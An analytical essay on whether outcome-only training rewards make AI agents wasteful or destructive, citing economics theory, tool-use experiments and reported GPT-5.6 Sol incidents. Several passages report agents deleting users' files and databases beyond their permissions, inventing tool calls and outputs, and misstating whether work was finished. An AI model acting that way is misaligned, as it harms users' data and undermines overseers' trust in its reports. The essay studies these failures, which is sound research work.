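Economists have studied a similar problem with employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who may then spend less time encouraging curiosity. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and does some of both kinds of work, their result for the best bonus comes down to

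bonus = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount displaced)

Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 1, a unit of unmeasured work is worth 0.8, and the worker gives up one unit of unmeasured work for each additional unit of measured work. The best bonus for a unit of measured work is then 0.2, far below its value of 1. If the unmeasured work were worth more than the measured work, the employer would do best to discourage the measured work.

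The result holds only if the two duties compete for the worker's time or attention. If doing more of one makes the other easier, a strong bonus improves both. Holmström and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage also assumes that the worker does some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it.

The comparison with AI training is loose because a model has no leisure or savings to protect, but its duties can still compete. An agent with 50 turns may have to use some of them to find out what a file is before deleting it, leaving fewer for the task. But reading a file before editing it also makes the edit more likely to work, so an outcome-only reward can encourage that kind of care without scoring it separately. The equivalent of a weaker bonus would be shorter training or a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Either would help only if the starting model was already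 careful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reached a harsher result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They modeled the world as a set of attributes that people value and gave a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the machine can always gain more of an included attribute by giving up some of an omitted one. If it keeps optimizing until nothing changes, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level.

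This conclusion also assumes that what the reward measures competes for resources with what it leaves out, and that the optimizer can make every trade between them that raises the reward. The contracts archive competes with the workbook for space when the drive is full. If the drive has plenty of space, deleting the archive gains the agent nothing, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Training also stops long before an agent has found all of these trades. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies include using an objective that accounts for the complete state, much like the older penalties for changing the environment, and letting people revise the objective as problems appear.

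Both results predict damage where something the reward omits competes with success at the task. They don't imply that outcome-only training always makes agents destructive, so the practical risk depends on how often such conflicts occur in the environments that developers use.

### Charging for each tool call

Tool calls are easier to study than deleted archives because a program can count them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter as a tool. With an outcome-only reward, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on a set of competition problems.

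Training then continued with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.05 for each tool call, and −1 for a wrong answer. Tool calls during training averaged 2.77, compared with 6.83 under the outcome-only reward.

Even after the charge, every correct answer earned a much higher reward than any wrong one. A correct answer that used the maximum of 16 calls still earned 1 − 16 × 0.05 = 0.2. Wrong answers incurred no additional charge, so the model couldn't raise its reward by giving up early on a hard problem. This design avoids the inaction trap that Li and Shi produced with proof-writing.

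Zeng and colleagues also give the condition under which a call is worthwhile:

Δ*P* > (λ ÷ *R*) × Δ*C*

Δ*P* is the increase in the chance of a correct answer, λ the charge per unit of cost, *R* the value of a correct answer and Δ*C* the additional cost. When λ is 0, any improvement is enough, even one additional correct answer in 10,000. In their experiment, a correct answer was worth 2 more than a wrong one, so a call had to add roughly 0.05 ÷ 2 = 2.5 percentage points. (The threshold was somewhat lower on hard problems because the model often escaped the charge by answering wrongly.)

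They tested the finished models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Model and test | Tool-call rounds, outcome only | Tool-call rounds, with charge | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 2.2 | 0.3 | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 40.0% | 35.8% |
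| 7B, AIME 2025 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| 32B, GSM8K | 0.5 | 0.1 | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 56.9% | 59.2% |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 54.7% | 53.3% |

The charge removed between half and nearly nine-tenths of the calls in every row. The smaller model's average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, mostly because of the 2024 exam. The model tried each of that exam's 30 problems eight times and gave ten fewer correct answers out of 240. That difference could be due to chance or to the loss of some useful calls on the hardest problems.

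This is fairly direct evidence that an outcome-only reward can leave a lot of waste in place, but weaker evidence about why the calls increased. Extra calls may have helped early in training and become unnecessary as the model improved, while the reward gave it no reason to drop them.

The same paper's comparison of existing models is less convincing. On easy problems, four models trained with outcome rewards averaged 1.42 calls, while six ordinary open models averaged 0.86. But one of the four, ReTool-32B, averaged 3.09, and the other three averaged 0.87, almost the same as the ordinary models.

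Training can also reduce unnecessary tool calls without an explicit penalty. Zeng and colleagues found that models often misjudge which problems they can solve unaided. They therefore showed ReTool-32B pairs of runs on the same problem and trained it to prefer the one with fewer calls. Its calls fell by 82.8% and its accuracy rose by 3%. This training still favored runs with fewer calls, which a plain outcome score doesn't do.

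All of these experiments used one tool on mathematics problems, where an extra Python call harms nobody. The closest equivalent for collateral changes is Li and Shi's Terminal-Bench experiment, in which a penalty sharply reduced violations.

### Invented tool calls

Training for success can also make an agent worse at recognizing when it should stop. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests, such as asking for the current time in a particular village, that each required one of 296 specific tools, and then withheld that tool. The agent should have replied that it couldn't help, but it often invented a tool and its output. In a second test, the agent had one unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

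Researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on tool-use tasks, using the same data and reward function. One version called tools directly, and the other had to write out its reasoning before acting.

| Training | Invented calls with no tool available | Invented or unsuitable calls with the wrong tool available | Reward on the tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
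| Direct tool calls | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning before each call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The second version earned twice the reward of the original model and almost never reported that it lacked the right tool. Its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, and its ability to follow instructions hardly changed. A company comparing success rates would have chosen it over the original.

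One possible explanation is that training never rewarded restraint. If every training task came with the tool it required, saying "I can't do this" always failed. But Yin and colleagues found that invented calls also increased when they trained the model on GSM8K, which involves no tools. The model had no opportunity to invent calls there, so the reward couldn't have favoured them, and something the model learned about solving problems must have carried over.

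The two versions in the table also suggest that the reward function alone doesn't explain the increase in invented calls. Both versions had the same reward function, but invented calls when no tool was available rose by 6.6 points in one and 55.4 in the other. Part of the gap may be because the version with the larger increase learned more, but its invented calls still rose about twice as much per unit of reward gained.

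Yin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the reasoning step. They also trained a model to prefer honest answers over invented calls, which reduced the problem but greatly lowered task performance. Their experiment shows that success and unwanted behaviour can rise together, but they did not test whether penalising invented calls during the original training would have prevented this.

### Searching on a misleading cue

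Yang and colleagues found that a search habit can spread through irrelevant labels. A label that the agent had learned to associate with searching raised its rate of pointless searches on mathematics problems by as much as 39.2 percentage points.

The agent formed the habit only for the tool it had learned to use well. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the mathematics problems. When the researchers attached programming labels to the mathematics problems, the labels caused almost no unnecessary Python use on one set of factual questions and only slight increases on another.

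They swapped the labels to test whether the labels explained this difference. Programming labels on the factual questions raised pointless searches by 3.5 points at most, even though the agent had learned to search. Search labels on the mathematics problems had no clear effect on the use of Python. The habit therefore seems to appear only when the agent uses the tool well and the label suits the tool.

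The strength of the association also mattered. For one label, Yang and colleagues varied the share of labelled training questions that came from the factual set.

| Labelled questions that were factual | Increase in pointless searches on hard mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

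The drop between 80% and 70% is weak evidence of a threshold because each row comes from a single training run of one 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions. The link with competence is based on only one tool that the model learned and one that it didn't, so other differences between searching and programming could explain it.

If the pattern holds for disruptive actions, an agent could learn to delete files even if doing so would not help it in deployment. It might learn in disposable test containers that deleting the largest file quickly clears a "disk full" error. It could then do the same on a company drive, even with enough turns to look for a safer solution. Training in varied environments, including some where that response fails, might weaken the association without an explicit penalty for deletion.

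### GPT-5.6 in simulated and real use

Evidence from commercial agents is more realistic but much harder to interpret. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue its employees' recorded coding sessions from the same points, and a monitoring model rated the final turn of each continuation. Sol took more actions than GPT-5.5 at level 3 of OpenAI's severity scale, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use, but describes the absolute rates as low.

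These rates are per turn, so they don't measure the share of users or projects affected. At a hypothetical rate of one serious action in 5,000 turns, a developer who gives an agent 50 turns a day would expect one every 100 working days. A company with 1,000 such developers would expect ten a day. OpenAI also warns that its employees use the model differently from customers, so its internal rate can't simply be applied to customers.

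OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding to the agent's eagerness to finish and its tendency to treat anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited as allowed. It suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI employees use a lot. Instructions that emphasize persistence can strengthen the effect.

Some of the increase could also come from better detection. The monitor judges sessions by reading the model's written reasoning, and in a separate test OpenAI found that Sol describes planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 does. OpenAI notes that this makes destructive behaviour easier to observe, but not necessarily more common. It does not make this point about the simulated coding sessions, but the same could be true there.

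Other results don't suggest that Sol is less careful in general. In tests of whether a model asks for confirmation when operating a computer, Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes messages and 0.93 on other actions, compared with 1.00, 0.98 and 0.94 for GPT-5.5. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented whether it had finished its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

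After the release on 9 July 2026, users began to report lost data. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (Indian Express, 2026) quotes three of them. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, which is a database that a live service depends on. Another developer lost files but had backups. The newspaper cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault.

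OpenAI acknowledged that it had found "a handful" of cases in which its model had deleted files, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. In these cases, users had enabled full access and were running the agent without a sandbox. OpenAI said that "the model makes an honest mistake" but that this should not happen even in that mode. It promised a post-mortem within days, changed its documentation to steer users towards safer settings and began adding safeguards.

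The mistake involved $HOME, a variable that holds the location of a user's personal files. The agent tried to point $HOME to a temporary folder and ended up deleting the user's real home folder. This can happen if the change doesn't take effect, or takes effect in a different command window, because a later command to delete everything in $HOME then deletes the user's own files.

### Error, permissions and autonomy

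OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since people make the same kind of slip on the command line. But calling the deletion a mistake only rules out intent, and training may still have contributed. An agent trained in a disposable container can empty the home folder there without losing anything of value, and the tests of its code may still pass. Checking what $HOME contains before deleting it takes an extra step and adds nothing to the reward. An outcome-only reward could therefore leave this error uncorrected, while a penalty for disruption could make it less common. Whether Sol's training included such cases is not public.

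Wide permissions also contributed, since a sandbox would have kept the agent away from the user's personal files. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, which draws on reporting by The Register, recounts that Lemos at first defended the model and blamed the earlier incident on the user's settings, but then the same thing happened to him. He also wrote that no other model had ever done this to him. Permissions explain how a wrong command could do so much damage, but not why the agent issued it.

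Greater autonomy gives an agent more opportunities to make mistakes. An agent that works for six hours issues more commands than one that stops after ten minutes to ask a question, so it can do more damage at the same error rate per command. A rapidly growing product will also generate more reports even if its error rate stays the same, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Sol's growth "insane" in the week of the complaints.

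OpenAI's simulation controls for part of this, because both models started from the same points and the monitor rated one turn from each. But a persistent model may still do more within a turn. Outcome rewards could also produce persistence, since an agent that gives up on a task scores 0 and one that tries another route might score 1. OpenAI does not say where Sol's persistence came from.

The explanations can all be true at once, and separating them would require details of the training. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to teach its models to refine their reasoning, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. It also says it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data, so Sol is not an example of outcome-only training. OpenAI doesn't publish the rewards, their relative sizes or the share of tasks that included something worth protecting. Sol's additional overreach could mean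 that a penalty for disruption was too small, covered too few actions or had nothing to do with the problem.

Comparisons between developers have the same weakness. Models with similar goal rates on SABENCH differ severalfold in unauthorized writes, but they also differ in size, data, instructions and other ways. A single incident is even weaker evidence. An agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS in April 2026, but the deletion doesn't show how the model was trained.

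Evidence on later models is mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less destructive than Sol, and if so, a more capable agent need not be more destructive. But in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the Codex user lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 in losses after a request to restart a server. Nobody appears to have verified that account. OpenAI now also tests for related habits, with separate evaluations in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) of whether the models obey restrictions and respect warnings.

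### The same model trained with and without the price

A controlled experiment could settle much of this. A developer would copy one partly trained model and continue training the copies on the same tasks, with the same instructions, permissions and number of updates. Only the penalty for disruption would differ. One group would have no penalty, a second would have one below the estimated break-even point, and a third would have one well above it. Each group would need several copies with different random seeds, because Li and Shi's results varied widely from seed to seed.

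The environments would have to contain things worth protecting and a simulated user who answers reasonable questions. Without the user, the experiment would partly measure the effect of having nobody to ask. A second set of environments that omits the user would show how large that effect is.

Before training, the developer should have the model attempt each task many times and compare the success rates of careful and disruptive runs. If the lack of a penalty causes disruption, then disruption in the group trained without one should rise most on tasks where disruptive runs succeeded more often than careful ones, and change little where the rates were equal. If it rises by the same amount on every task, a general trait such as persistence is a better explanation. If it rises just as much in the groups trained with a penalty, the penalty isn't working as its supporters expect.

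The final test should use new environments and kinds of damage that the penalty did not cover. For example, a model penalised for deleting files could be tested on tasks involving calendars and customer records. GPT-5.3-Codex's mixed results with users' edits show why success on the trained behaviour isn't enough.

Testing would be affordable if the environments made damage fairly common. A developer would need about 900 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a disruption rate of 5% from one of 2.5%, plus more to allow for differences between seeds. The additional training would cost far more. A laboratory could reduce that cost by repeating only the last stage of reinforcement learning, once with its existing penalty for overwriting data and once without. Academic researchers could run the complete experiment on small open models. Repeating it with models of several sizes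 would show whether the effect grows as agents become more competent, as Yang and colleagues' results suggest it might.
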